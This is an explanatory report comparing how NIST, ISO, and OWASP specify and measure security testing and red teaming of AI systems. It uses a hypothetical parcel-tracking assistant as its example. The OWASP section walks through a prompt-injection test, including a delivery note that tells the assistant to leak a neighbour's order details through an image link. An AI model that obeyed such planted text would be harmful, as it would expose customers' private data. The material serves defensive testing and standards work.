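Feffer and colleagues found similar variety in 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. In 20, people tested by hand, and in 42 they also used AI, for example to write the attacks. Another 14 used algorithms to search for prompts that worked, and 28 attacked a particular part of the system. Some papers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could poison the training data. Only 33 papers looked at harms that people generally agree are unacceptable, such as leaking private information. Most focused on contested harms, such as hate speech, where two reviewers might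 disagree on whether an attack had succeeded.

Many organisations' comments to NIST supported the complaint. Google called red teaming a "catch-all" term for AI safety testing, and companies with red-teaming experience asked for clearer guidance. Commenters disagreed about external red teaming. Google wanted it only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while civil society groups such as Mozilla called for independent testers.

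The researchers concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They could not fully see what companies do in private, and the models they covered are now several generations old. But they also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their objection is much stronger against citing red teaming as proof of safety than against using it to find problems.

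Later work suggests that the confusion persists. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper in favour of public red teaming, concedes that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want red teaming to cover the whole development lifecycle and the people around a system, and complain that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define it by who does it, as a third-party evaluation.

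An exercise can count as red teaming under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose the agency's own engineers spend a week planting false records in the parcel assistant's training data. Spring and Bawa's definition would exclude this because the engineers aren't a third party, and the part 8 proposers would exclude it because the attack doesn't use prompts. Majumdar and colleagues could count it as part of a wider exercise.

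Spring and Bawa nevertheless make a good case for building on software testing, as ISO and IEC plan to do. They argue that conventional software also has safety risks, must handle unexpected inputs and can behave unpredictably. In the 1980s, for example, a timing error in the software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths, and errors of that kind are often hard to reproduce. AI evaluators can therefore borrow established ways to plan tests, repeat them and record the results. The comparison works less well for coverage, because braking-system engineers can model slippery roads and sudden pedestrians, but nobody has a comparable model of everything a hostile customer might type.

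### What a common specification could fix

The planned contents of TS 42119-7 address several of these complaints. Shared definitions would help a buyer understand what a supplier means by red teaming, and a section on objectives and attack vectors would encourage teams to choose their targets before they start. The reporting procedures could help most. Feffer and colleagues want every report to include at least the resources used, how well the exercise met goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the system, which would let the retailer tell a 40-minute exercise from a six-month one.

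Other complaints concern matters that the published scope doesn't mention, namely the red team's qualifications, the minimum effort, the acceptable number of successful attacks and who must fix the problems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams and the organisations they test hold each other accountable, as their counterparts in cybersecurity do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and proposes specifications that define the attacker's capabilities, criteria for approving elite red teams in advance, and recommended deadlines for fixing the problems those teams find. Enforcing the deadlines would still depend on regulation or the organisation's own policies.

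TS 42119-7 will be guidance, so a red team will also be free to ignore the parts it finds inconvenient. Stricter rules would carry a different risk. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. If the agency could lose a contract whenever an attack succeeds, it has a reason to give its red team a narrow scope and little time.

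A specification can avoid some of this by standardising the plan and the report while letting the team choose the attacks. That would make it easier to compare how hard two teams tried, although their success rates would still depend on their skill.

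## NIST's security controls and how they are assessed

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and SP 800-53A contains procedures for assessing them. Together they standardise what an assessor must find out but leave most of the choice of method open. NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI and, separately, writing guidance on how to measure what AI systems do. Neither effort has yet produced instructions for attacking a model to test whether a control works.

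### The catalogue and the assessment procedures

Both publications belong to NIST's Risk Management Framework, a sequence of steps for managing security risk. According to *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the 2014 edition of SP 800-53A, an organisation uses the catalogue to select its controls, then uses the procedures to assess and monitor them. NIST wrote the procedures for federal agencies but encourages state governments and companies to consider them too. NIST replaced that edition in January 2022 and updated the new one in November 2023 (NIST, 2022).

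NIST uses "control" to mean both a safeguard and the sentence that prescribes it in the SP 800-53 catalogue. A control in the catalogue therefore reads much like a requirement in ETSI's baseline.

The assessor must determine whether the organisation has implemented a control correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. A control can meet the first two criteria but not the third. For example, a filter that scans the parcel assistant's answers for addresses could run as designed and still miss an address spelled out in words.

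NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), which announced the draft of the current edition, describes the assessment procedures as a starting point that organisations can tailor. Organisations can use the procedures to assess themselves or bring in an independent assessor.

### Least privilege, from the control to the finding

Control AC-6, on least privilege, allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the authorised access they need for their assigned tasks, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. The parcel assistant is such a process. It acts for the signed-in customer, so it needs access only to that customer's orders.

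The catalogue also has enhancements, which add to a basic control. AC-6(8) requires an organisation to prevent certain software from running at a higher privilege level than the person using it, and lets the organisation specify which software. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, and its *Access Control* specifies any software except what the provider has explicitly documented. An assistant that can search every customer's orders on behalf of a customer who may see only their own has the kind of excess privilege that this enhancement is meant to prevent.

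SP 800-53A turns each control into one or more determination statements, which follow the control's wording. For AC-6, the assessor has to determine whether people and processes have only the access their tasks require. The statements can be very short, as in this one from SP 800-171A, a sister document for organisations outside the government, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Least Privilege Assessment [b]*: "access to privileged accounts is authorized in accordance with the principle of least privilege". Such a statement adds little to the control itself, so most of the assessor's work is gathering evidence.

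*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a collection of excerpts from SP 800-53A, defines three methods for doing this.

To **examine** a control, the assessor reviews documents, observes activities or inspects the safeguards themselves. For AC-6(7), a related enhancement on reviewing users' privileges, ATO Pathways lists records to examine, such as the access control policy, the privileges assigned to each role and the privileges that have been removed. At the retailer, the assessor could compare the database permissions in the assistant's design with those in the current configuration.

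In an **interview**, the assessor talks to the people responsible for a control. They might mention things the design document wouldn't show. For example, a database administrator might say that an engineer gave the assistant wider access during the Christmas rush and that nobody has withdrawn it.

To **test** a safeguard, the assessor operates it under specified conditions and compares what happens with what should happen. For example, they could use the assistant's credentials to request another customer's order and check that the database refuses.

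Two settings, depth and coverage, determine how much work each method involves. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is the number and range of things the assessor looks at. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. A comprehensive test assumes substantial knowledge of the system's internals, such as its source code. The retailer can probably provide that knowledge for its database, but not for a language model it rents from another company over the internet.

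The assessor doesn't have to apply every method to everything. Under NIST's procedures, the quality of an assessment depends on the reasons for choosing particular methods, which lets a good assessor concentrate on the riskiest parts of a system. Two assessors can therefore reach the same finding from very different evidence.

Assessors mark each determination statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" indicates a potential anomaly that the organisation may need to address, and senior managers then decide what to do about the risk. Common Criteria is stricter, because a single fail makes the overall verdict a fail. Under NIST's procedures, the retailer's managers could accept an "other than satisfied" on AC-6 if they thought another control limited the damage.

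NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* describes worked examples, written by an interagency group, that list specific actions for assessors to take under each determination statement. The examples match Revision 3 of the control catalogue, which is now at Revision 5. The group has disbanded and NIST will not produce examples for later revisions, but assessors can still adapt the old ones.

Even those examples don't include test scripts, which an assessor may have to write for a particular operating system or application. Writing them is manageable for AC-6 because an engineer can query a database's list of permissions, but a language model has no such list of what it will disclose.

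### What an overlay adds

An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or situation. It selects the relevant controls and can change their wording, fill in their blanks or add guidance. NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025. In the concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the agency argued that AI differs from traditional software in its risks to model integrity and training data and in its potential for misuse. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

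The project was originally called COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 20 October 2026 it became COSIS, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST has not altered the documents it had already issued, and the new name doesn't signal a narrower focus on more advanced systems. The project still has the same five use cases:

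- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The parcel assistant fits the first case. If it could also act for a customer, for instance by redirecting a parcel, the retailer might need the overlay for single agents too. NIST (2026) expects organisations to combine overlays in this way, according to an annotated outline it prepared for a January workshop.

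In the outline, NIST also assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented NIST's moderate baseline, so the overlays concentrate on what AI adds. The baselines, defined in SP 800-53B, are sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A federal agency may well have implemented the moderate baseline, but a small retailer that adopted only the AI overlay would lack much of the assumed protection. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

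NIST develops each overlay in three steps. It first maps the attacks and mitigations in NIST AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that the moderate baseline already includes. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to the use case. Each entry in the overlay lists the codes of the relevant attacks, so a reader can trace a control to the threat it addresses.

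The drafts are late. NIST first aimed to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. When NIST updated the project page in October to announce the new name, it still had only the concept paper and the outline. In January, NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allowed.

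### The outline for predictive AI

The outline covers predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. NIST gives two business examples. In one, a model analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the employer updates it after seeing which candidates succeed.

NIST's entry for AC-6 extends least privilege to the services, models and data pipelines that make up such a system. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring agents separate identities, each with access only to the data and computing resources it needs. In the CV example, the service that scores applications should be able to read new CVs but not change the training data. Otherwise, an attacker who took over that service could also corrupt the next version of the model.

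The outline gives 11 controls and enhancements as examples. Five, including AC-6, are already in the moderate baseline, and six are additions. NIST does not mark any of them for a change to the control's wording. It fills in a blank for only one, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, where it recommends a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. All other AI-specific material is guidance in the discussion sections.

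This makes the overlay easy to adopt, since an assessor can keep using the existing SP 800-53A procedure for AC-6. But the determination statement for AC-6 follows the control's unchanged wording, so the assessor has to read the overlay's discussion to know that a training pipeline should have its own identity. An organisation could argue that a suggestion in the discussion isn't part of the control.

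The mapping to attacks has a similar limit. SC-7(10), on preventing data from leaving the system, lists five codes from the taxonomy. Its discussion explains that an attacker who already knows part of the training data can extract more of it, and that tests can look for places where an attacker could introduce such material. This gives a tester a useful idea for an attack, but it doesn't specify which records to try, how often to try them or how much extracted data would count as a failure.

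Some of the guidance will also need rethinking for language models. Under SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking inputs for system-level commands, much as web applications check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. This is reasonable for a CV screener with clearly defined input fields, but it will catch less in the parcel assistant, where a malicious instruction can be an ordinary English sentence.

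### Penetration testing as a control

Besides its worked examples, the outline names another 48 controls and enhancements but gives no guidance on applying them to AI. They include CA-8, which covers penetration testing, and SA-11(5), which covers penetration testing as part of the developer's own testing and evaluation. NIST is therefore proposing penetration testing as a control itself, alongside safeguards such as access restrictions and output filters.

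Like ETSI's testing provisions, CA-8 requires a test but doesn't specify a passing result, so the retailer could satisfy it even if the parcel assistant failed the test badly. The leak would have to count against another control, such as AC-6, or lead the managers to reconsider the risk.

Under SP 800-53A, a penetration tester simulates a particular class of attacker, working with the documents such an attacker would probably have. The test plan must define at least six things, and the last column below shows how a tester might define them for the parcel assistant.

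| The plan must define | Examples in SP 800-53A | Possible entry for the parcel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Facilities, users, organisational groups | A copy of the live assistant with the same model, prompt and permissions, connected to a test order database |
| Attack surface | Servers, web applications, email accounts | The chat window and the documents the assistant can search |
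| Threat source | Casual attacker, insider, criminal organisation | A customer with an ordinary account |
| Attacker's objective | Administrator access to the network | A neighbour's address |
| Level of effort | Time and resources | One tester for one evening |
| Rules of engagement | None | No attacks on the live site or on real customers' accounts |

This plan would supply much of the detail that ETSI leaves out when it requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The tester must also document every exploited vulnerability and keep a verifiable log. The results should show how much effort the break-in took, as a measure of the system's resistance to attack. A buyer could then see whether the assistant failed after ten minutes or resisted attack all evening, which a bare pass would not show.

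However, NIST wrote these instructions for ordinary IT systems. Someone who breaks into a server through a misconfigured account can usually do it again the same way, but a prompt might extract a home address from a model once and then fail 50 times. The instructions don't cover how often to repeat an attack, whether to start each attempt in a new conversation, or how to score an answer that gives the right street but the wrong house number. They also don't explain how to adapt an attack to the model's replies.

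*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* says an organisation can view penetration testing as a way to understand the system and uncover weaknesses rather than to verify its security features. Wood and Duggan similarly warn that red teaming is not an audit. But this view of penetration testing leaves the assessor without a rule for deciding when a model's resistance to attack is "satisfied".

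Neither SP 800-53A nor the AI outline explains how to carry out a penetration test on a model. The overlay for generative AI may eventually do so, but NIST plans to release it after the predictive AI volume.

### NIST's guidance on measurement

A separate group of NIST documents covers measuring AI systems. Many come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models with their developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft explains how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose a benchmark, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. It applies to language models and AI agents, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

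AI 800-2 would help the retailer run a list of known injection prompts consistently. But it mainly covers capability, meaning how well a model can perform a task, while security depends on how a system behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a passage in which NIST acknowledges this focus and says that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

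The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. The same agent could succeed at a task in one run and fail in another, or fail because somebody had reworded the instructions. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, test variations in wording and conditions, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. All three would be useful in security tests because one bad answer can be enough to cause harm.

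NIST's AI 800-3, a report on statistical models, describes a way to analyse repeated runs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains the report's main distinction, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions.

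The same distinction applies to leaks. Let pᵢ be the probability that the parcel assistant leaks an address in response to prompt i. The benchmark leak rate is the average of pᵢ over the prompts in the test, and the generalized rate is the average over all similar prompts. The generalized rate is harder to estimate precisely because the test includes only a sample of those prompts. A clear difference between two assistants on one set of 500 prompts may therefore not give a buyer good reason to expect a difference on another set.

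AI 800-3 also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. If p is the average leak rate, the total variance for a single attempt with a randomly chosen prompt is:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose two assistants each leak in 1% of attempts, so the total variance is 0.0099 for both. The first always leaks on five of the 500 prompts and never on the rest, which puts all of the variance in the first term. The second has a 1% chance of leaking on every prompt, which puts all of the variance in the second term. The developer of the first assistant can investigate five weaknesses, but an attacker who finds one of them can use it every time. The developer of the second has no particular prompt to investigate, and an attacker only has to keep trying.

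NIST estimates these components with generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can account for the difficulty of each question. It demonstrated the method on results from 22 language models and three general benchmarks. The method usually gives more precise estimates than simple averages, but it needs more assumptions about the data. Generalized accuracy treats the test questions as a sample from a wider population. This assumption is a particular problem in security because a determined attacker searches that population for the most damaging prompts, and a low average leak rate can't rule out one prompt that works every time.

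NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft of AI 200-2 in August for organisations whose needs don't match an existing benchmark. The framework is a four-stage method for building a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The resulting "TEVV-Athlon" tests a system through a set of events and tools, which produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

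The retailer could use this framework to design an event in which testers try to extract a neighbour's address. The framework is the most adaptable of NIST's measurement documents and applies to agents as well as language models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. But each organisation sets its own targets, as with ETSI's continuous assessments, so the results may be hard to compare.

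### An international guide that leaves out red teaming

Government bodies from other countries have begun to build on NIST's work. In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, the independent testers a retailer might hire.

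It explicitly excludes safeguard or "red-team" testing, even automated tests, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes evaluations of agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and advice on building new evaluations or interpreting the results. The network refers readers to other guidance for agents, including AI 800-2, but gives no reference for red teaming.

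The exclusion is understandable because the network expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new evaluators run. Some of its advice would still improve a red-team exercise. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which could expose a faulty leak detector. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy to score by machine.

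The network advises evaluators who compare models to always score the answers by the same criteria, but says they may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. A red team could likewise adapt its attacks to each assistant and use one definition of a leak for all of them.

### The gap between controls and measurement

The gap is small for controls such as AC-6, because the database enforces the restriction and an assessor can check it without predicting the model's output. Organisations that use AI can already protect themselves considerably by choosing such controls.

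The gap is much wider for controls that depend on the model's behaviour, such as a filter on its answers or an instruction not to reveal personal data. NIST can prescribe the safeguard in its catalogue and help assessors analyse the results with its statistical guidance, but the assessors have to devise the attack themselves. Assessors of ordinary IT also have to write their own test scripts, but they can draw on established tools and decades of shared experience. The variety that Feffer and colleagues found in AI red teaming suggests that model testers don't yet have an equivalent.

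NIST has relevant experience because its staff have run their own agent-hijacking tests. The results of such tests would fit in the January outline under SA-15(1), on quality metrics. There, NIST suggests benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack and does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own targets. An attack success rate from a penetration test could be one of those metrics, if somebody specified how to measure it.

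NIST left a blank in control AC-6(8), and FedRAMP gave cloud providers a common value for it. An overlay for generative AI could do the same for penetration tests under CA-8, without a new catalogue of controls. It could set the attacker's profile, the minimum effort, the number of repetitions and the leak rate that should prevent a release. Until such an overlay exists, a buyer who relies on CA-8 would have to put those terms in the contract.

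## OWASP's verification standard and its testing guides

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a list of security requirements for AI systems. Each requirement begins with the words "Verify that", so the standard is addressed to testers more directly than ETSI's baseline or NIST's catalogue. But the requirements rarely include instructions for verifying them, so testers have to consult the wiki that accompanies the standard or one of three separate OWASP guides.

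### What AISVS contains

OWASP modelled AISVS on its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a set of requirements for web applications. ASVS dates from 2008, and arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes it as guidance that development teams can use directly in code reviews, testing and procurement. AISVS 1.0 came out on 24 June 2026 during an OWASP conference in Vienna, according to *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026), a blog post by Xygeni, a security vendor that exhibited there.

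The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics ranging from training data and access control to agents and monitoring. One chapter covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data. Xygeni counted 514 requirements in 14 chapters, and OWASP (2026) advertised more than 400 in its conference programme. Those figures probably come from earlier drafts, since OWASP's repository lists 191.

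Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that deal with customers or process personal data. Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The parcel assistant belongs at Level 2.

AISVS supplies the technical checks that governance documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 lack, and leaves governance to those documents. OWASP says that AISVS is not a governance framework, a risk management framework or a list of recommended tools. Every requirement should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". OWASP's *Preface* to the working draft adds that conformance should be objectively verifiable through testing, inspection or audit, and rules out subjective guidance.

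### How testable is the wording?

Requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A credential is a secret, such as a key, that an AI agent uses to prove its identity to other software. The parcel assistant might have one for the order database. If the retailer replaces the key regularly, a stolen copy works only until the next replacement.

A tester can check most of this using the written schedule and the database's record of when it issued each key. The tester can also try last month's key and confirm that the database refuses it. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so replacing the key once every ten years would satisfy it. The tester also has to decide whether one missed replacement counts as a failure. Even if the evidence shows that the control exists and runs, the control may not stop a thief, who may need the key for only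 a few minutes.

Chapter 11, on adversarial robustness, is harder to test. The wording discussed here comes from OWASP's *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a partly translated Japanese edition of the working draft. The draft chapter has 41 requirements, while the chapters of version 1.0 average 16, so the final numbers and wording may differ.

Draft requirement 11.1.2 requires a version-controlled test suite of red-team prompts and jailbreak probes, run on every model update or release. The evidence is a dated history of the suite and a log of each run, which the tester can compare with the release dates. The tester must decide what counts as an update. If the AI company changes its hosted model without telling the agency, the agency won't know that a run is due. Like ETSI's testing provisions and NIST's CA-8, the requirement has no pass mark, so it checks only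 that a test exists.

Draft requirement 11.2.4 goes further by calling for adaptive attacks to confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". This checks whether the defences work, but only relative to the previous release. An assistant that leaks in 30% of attempts can pass if the previous release leaked just as often.

The word "measurable" creates another problem, because a tester who makes fewer attempts is more likely to find no measurable loss. Suppose the true leak rate doubles from 5% to 10% between releases, and the tester sees exactly those rates. With 100 attempts on each release, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts on each, it is more than four standard errors.

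Adaptive attacks also have to change with the defence, so the tester can't just rerun last year's prompts and compare the scores. One solution is to hold the effort constant, for example by giving the same team a week with each release, but the draft leaves that choice to the tester.

**Draft requirement 11.3.3** covers membership inference, which is telling whether a record was in the training data. Simulated attacks must show an accuracy that does not "meaningfully exceed random guessing". Of the four requirements, this comes closest to specifying a numerical outcome, because random guessing is right 50% of the time when half the tested records are from the training data.

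The tester still has to decide how much above 50% is meaningful, and an average can hide a serious leak. Suppose a tester has 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 others. An attack identifies ten of the training records with certainty and guesses at the remaining 1,990. It will be right about 1,005 times, an accuracy of 50.25%. That is close to chance, even though the attack has violated ten customers' privacy. The retailer can't run this test on a rented model, because it doesn't know which records the AI company used for training.

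The draft has three requirements for adaptive attacks (11.2.4, 11.3.3 and one on stress-testing detectors), all at Level 3. If version 1.0 kept those levels, the parcel assistant could reach Level 2 without anyone designing an attack against its particular defences.

### The Research Wiki

The Research Wiki fills in some of what the requirements omit. OWASP describes it as covering all 191 requirements across 60 pages, with three columns for each:

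| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Threat Mitigated | Attack techniques, known vulnerabilities and real incidents that the control defends against |
| Verification Approach | Audit steps, tools and evidence to collect |
| Gaps & Notes | The maturity of the tools, open research questions and caveats |

AISVS therefore gives testers a starting point for every requirement, while those using ETSI's baseline may still be waiting for the conformance document. If the column on gaps shows that no mature tool exists for a requirement, buyers also have reason to question a supplier who reports an easy pass.

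The testing method, however, is not part of the standard. OWASP presents the wiki as context "beyond the requirement text", so a tester can choose different steps and still assess the same requirement. OWASP locks the text of each release, but contributors can revise a wiki at any time, so two laboratories that assess the same product against version 1.0 a year apart might follow different instructions.

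Attacks and tools change quickly, so it helps to keep the testing steps in a wiki, which can be updated without a new edition of the standard. The wiki can also recommend tools while the standard stays neutral between vendors. However, a claim to meet "v1.0-C9.4.3", the reference format OWASP prefers, identifies the exact requirement but not how anyone checked it. A buyer who wants the wiki's steps followed should put them in the contract, with the date of the page.

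### Three guides to testing

OWASP classes the AI Testing Guide, a separate project, as an incubator, its label for early-stage projects. hackernoobtips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, an unsigned blog post, reports that the first version offers a repeatable method for testing security, reliability and responsible deployment. The guide therefore has a wider scope than AISVS, which leaves out anything that doesn't reduce a security, privacy or safety risk.

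The GenAI Red Teaming Guide is for teams that plan and run attack exercises. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *Announcing the OWASP Gen AI Red Teaming Guide* describes the guide's quick-start section, threat modelling section, techniques and advice on continuous monitoring. The guide covers toxicity and bias as well as data exposure and API misuse, so using it requires people from law and ethics and security engineers. OWASP encourages organisations to adapt the checklists to their own needs, which makes the guide more useful inside a company than for comparing companies.

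The same project has since published a taxonomy of red teaming for agents and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor, both of which OWASP (2026) announced in March. Security companies sponsor the project, so a buyer may want to compare the vendor criteria with independent advice.

The third guide is the OWASP AI Exchange, whose contributors claim to have shaped ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The claim about the EU standard is plausible because the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, is co-editor of that standard, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The Exchange's 383 pages include a section on AI security testing. Until ISO finishes its red-teaming specification, that section is one of the more detailed public procedures a tester can follow.

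### A test with a definite answer

Some tests in the AI Exchange, such as querying the search index directly, require no judgement about the model's behaviour. In OWASP's example, the tester gives one group exclusive access to a document, loads it through the normal pipeline and runs the same query twice, once as a member of the group and once as an outsider. The system fails the test if the outsider's results contain any piece of the document.

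The tester first confirms that the member can retrieve at least one piece of the document. Otherwise, a poorly worded query or a document that was never indexed would look like successful access control. OWASP also recommends running the tests against a deliberately vulnerable system to confirm that they detect the violations they should.

For the parcel assistant, the tester could create an order for one customer and search for it from another customer's account. The tester could then share the order with the second customer, revoke that access and search again, since a cached copy might still be available. These tests can run automatically, and two testers who use the same accounts and records should reach the same verdict.

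### A prompt-injection test from start to verdict

The AI Exchange's test for prompt injection has nine steps and leaves much more to the tester. First, the tester collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and checks that they cover the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, confusing the model about its role and encoding the request. OWASP tells the tester to leave out attacks whose risk the organisation would accept. Two retailers that accept different risks will therefore start with different sets of attacks, and their attack success rates won't be comparable.

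The second step is to tailor the attacks to the system. OWASP's example is a car dealership whose chatbot shouldn't quote prices. For the parcel assistant, the obvious target is another customer's order history. If the assistant can also send emails, the tester should try to make it email the stolen data to an attacker.

In the third step, the tester pairs each attack with a way of detecting whether it succeeded. A program can search for a customer's name in an answer, but a person or another AI model may be needed to recognise a subtler leak. OWASP advises sending the attacks through the complete system rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes the filters used in production.

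The fourth step covers indirect injection. Suppose the shop lets people track gifts, and an attacker sends the neighbour a present. In the delivery note, the attacker instructs the assistant to add the neighbour's recent order details to the web address of an image on the attacker's site. When the neighbour asks where the parcel is, the assistant reads the note. If it obeys and the neighbour's browser loads the image, the attacker receives the order details.

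The restricted database search is the retailer's best control against direct requests, but it doesn't stop this attack because the assistant is acting for the neighbour, who is entitled to see those orders. OWASP notes that the attacker in an indirect injection is typically not the current user. The tester must therefore plant the note where a real customer would write it and let it reach the model by the normal route.

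In the fifth step, the tester varies the attacks with synonyms, encodings and format changes, mainly to see whether they get past the detectors. In the sixth, the tester runs everything several times on the production configuration. The delivery-note attack might, for example, succeed in three of 100 runs.

In the seventh and eighth steps, the tester uses that number to reach a verdict, judging how severe the harm is and then how likely the attack is. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know the prompts, which makes direct attacks likely. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether someone can plant the text unnoticed, and here any customer can write a delivery note. OWASP also warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they are rare. The retailer should probably record a fail, even though 97 runs were clean.

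OWASP gives little weight to how many variations an attacker must try before one works. Tools for generating variations are widely available, so a system that withstands many of them mostly deters people who make no effort. In the ninth step, the tester repeats the test regularly, at least before each deployment, and reviews the set of attacks.

### Tracing the result back to AISVS

The prompt-injection test comes with a list of the threats it covers, but the list doesn't extend to AISVS requirements. A tester who wants to use the result in an AISVS assessment has to match the two. With the draft wording of chapter 11, a reasonable matching would be:

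| Part of the test | Draft requirement | What the test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping and rerunning the attack set | 11.1.2: run a version-controlled test suite on every release | A dated run of the suite |
| Scoring the answers by program | 11.1.3: measure the rate of harmful content and flag regressions | A rate, if the organisation counts leaks as harmful content |
| Planting the delivery note | 11.6.1: pass untrusted inputs through anomaly detection | A record of whether the detector examined the note |
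| Varying the attacks | 11.6.4: stress-test the detectors, including with adaptive attacks | Some evidence, but generic variations aren't designed for a particular detector |

If the assistant reads delivery notes through MCP, the fourth step also supports a version 1.0 requirement to screen tool responses for indirect prompt injection. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists this requirement in its summary of the MCP chapter.

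The matching exposes a weakness in the draft, because the delivery-note attack could succeed without breaching the first three requirements in the table. The suite ran on schedule, the program recorded a leak rate no worse than before, and the detector checked the note but missed the instruction. The leak would count as a failure only if it breached another requirement, perhaps one on output control.

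OWASP has published other resources that help readers get from a risk to a control. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. In April 2026, OWASP, NIST and five other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance. The AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy, which the SANS Institute says links terms, controls and concepts across the participating standards. Readers still have to match a particular test to a numbered AISVS requirement themselves. With the Research Wiki, testers can work in the other direction, starting from a requirement and looking up how to verify it.

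### Are checklists good enough?

The best argument for a checklist like AISVS is that everyone answers the same questions. A retailer choosing between three agencies can ask each for evidence on v1.0-C9.4.3, compare the replies, and ask again next year to see what has changed. According to the abstract of *OWASP AISVS* (Komenda, 2026), Rico Komenda, one of the project's leaders, wants requirements that testers can evaluate consistently. That aim is realistic for credentials and access rules.

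A checklist also helps before there is a system to test. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes how the consultancy sends AISVS questions to developers during design. One question is how the system will keep different users' prompts and memory apart, which is expensive to change after launch. Blueinfy reports fewer redesigns and less work to fix problems, though it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the method. Someone also has to check the developers' answers before they count as evidence.

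Beard, who works for the assurance firm LRQA, argues that AISVS can turn governance policies into evidence that the controls work. He warns against treating the standard as an annual checklist and recommends using it to strengthen penetration tests. LRQA sells such tests, but the advice is sound for an assistant whose model may change several times a year.

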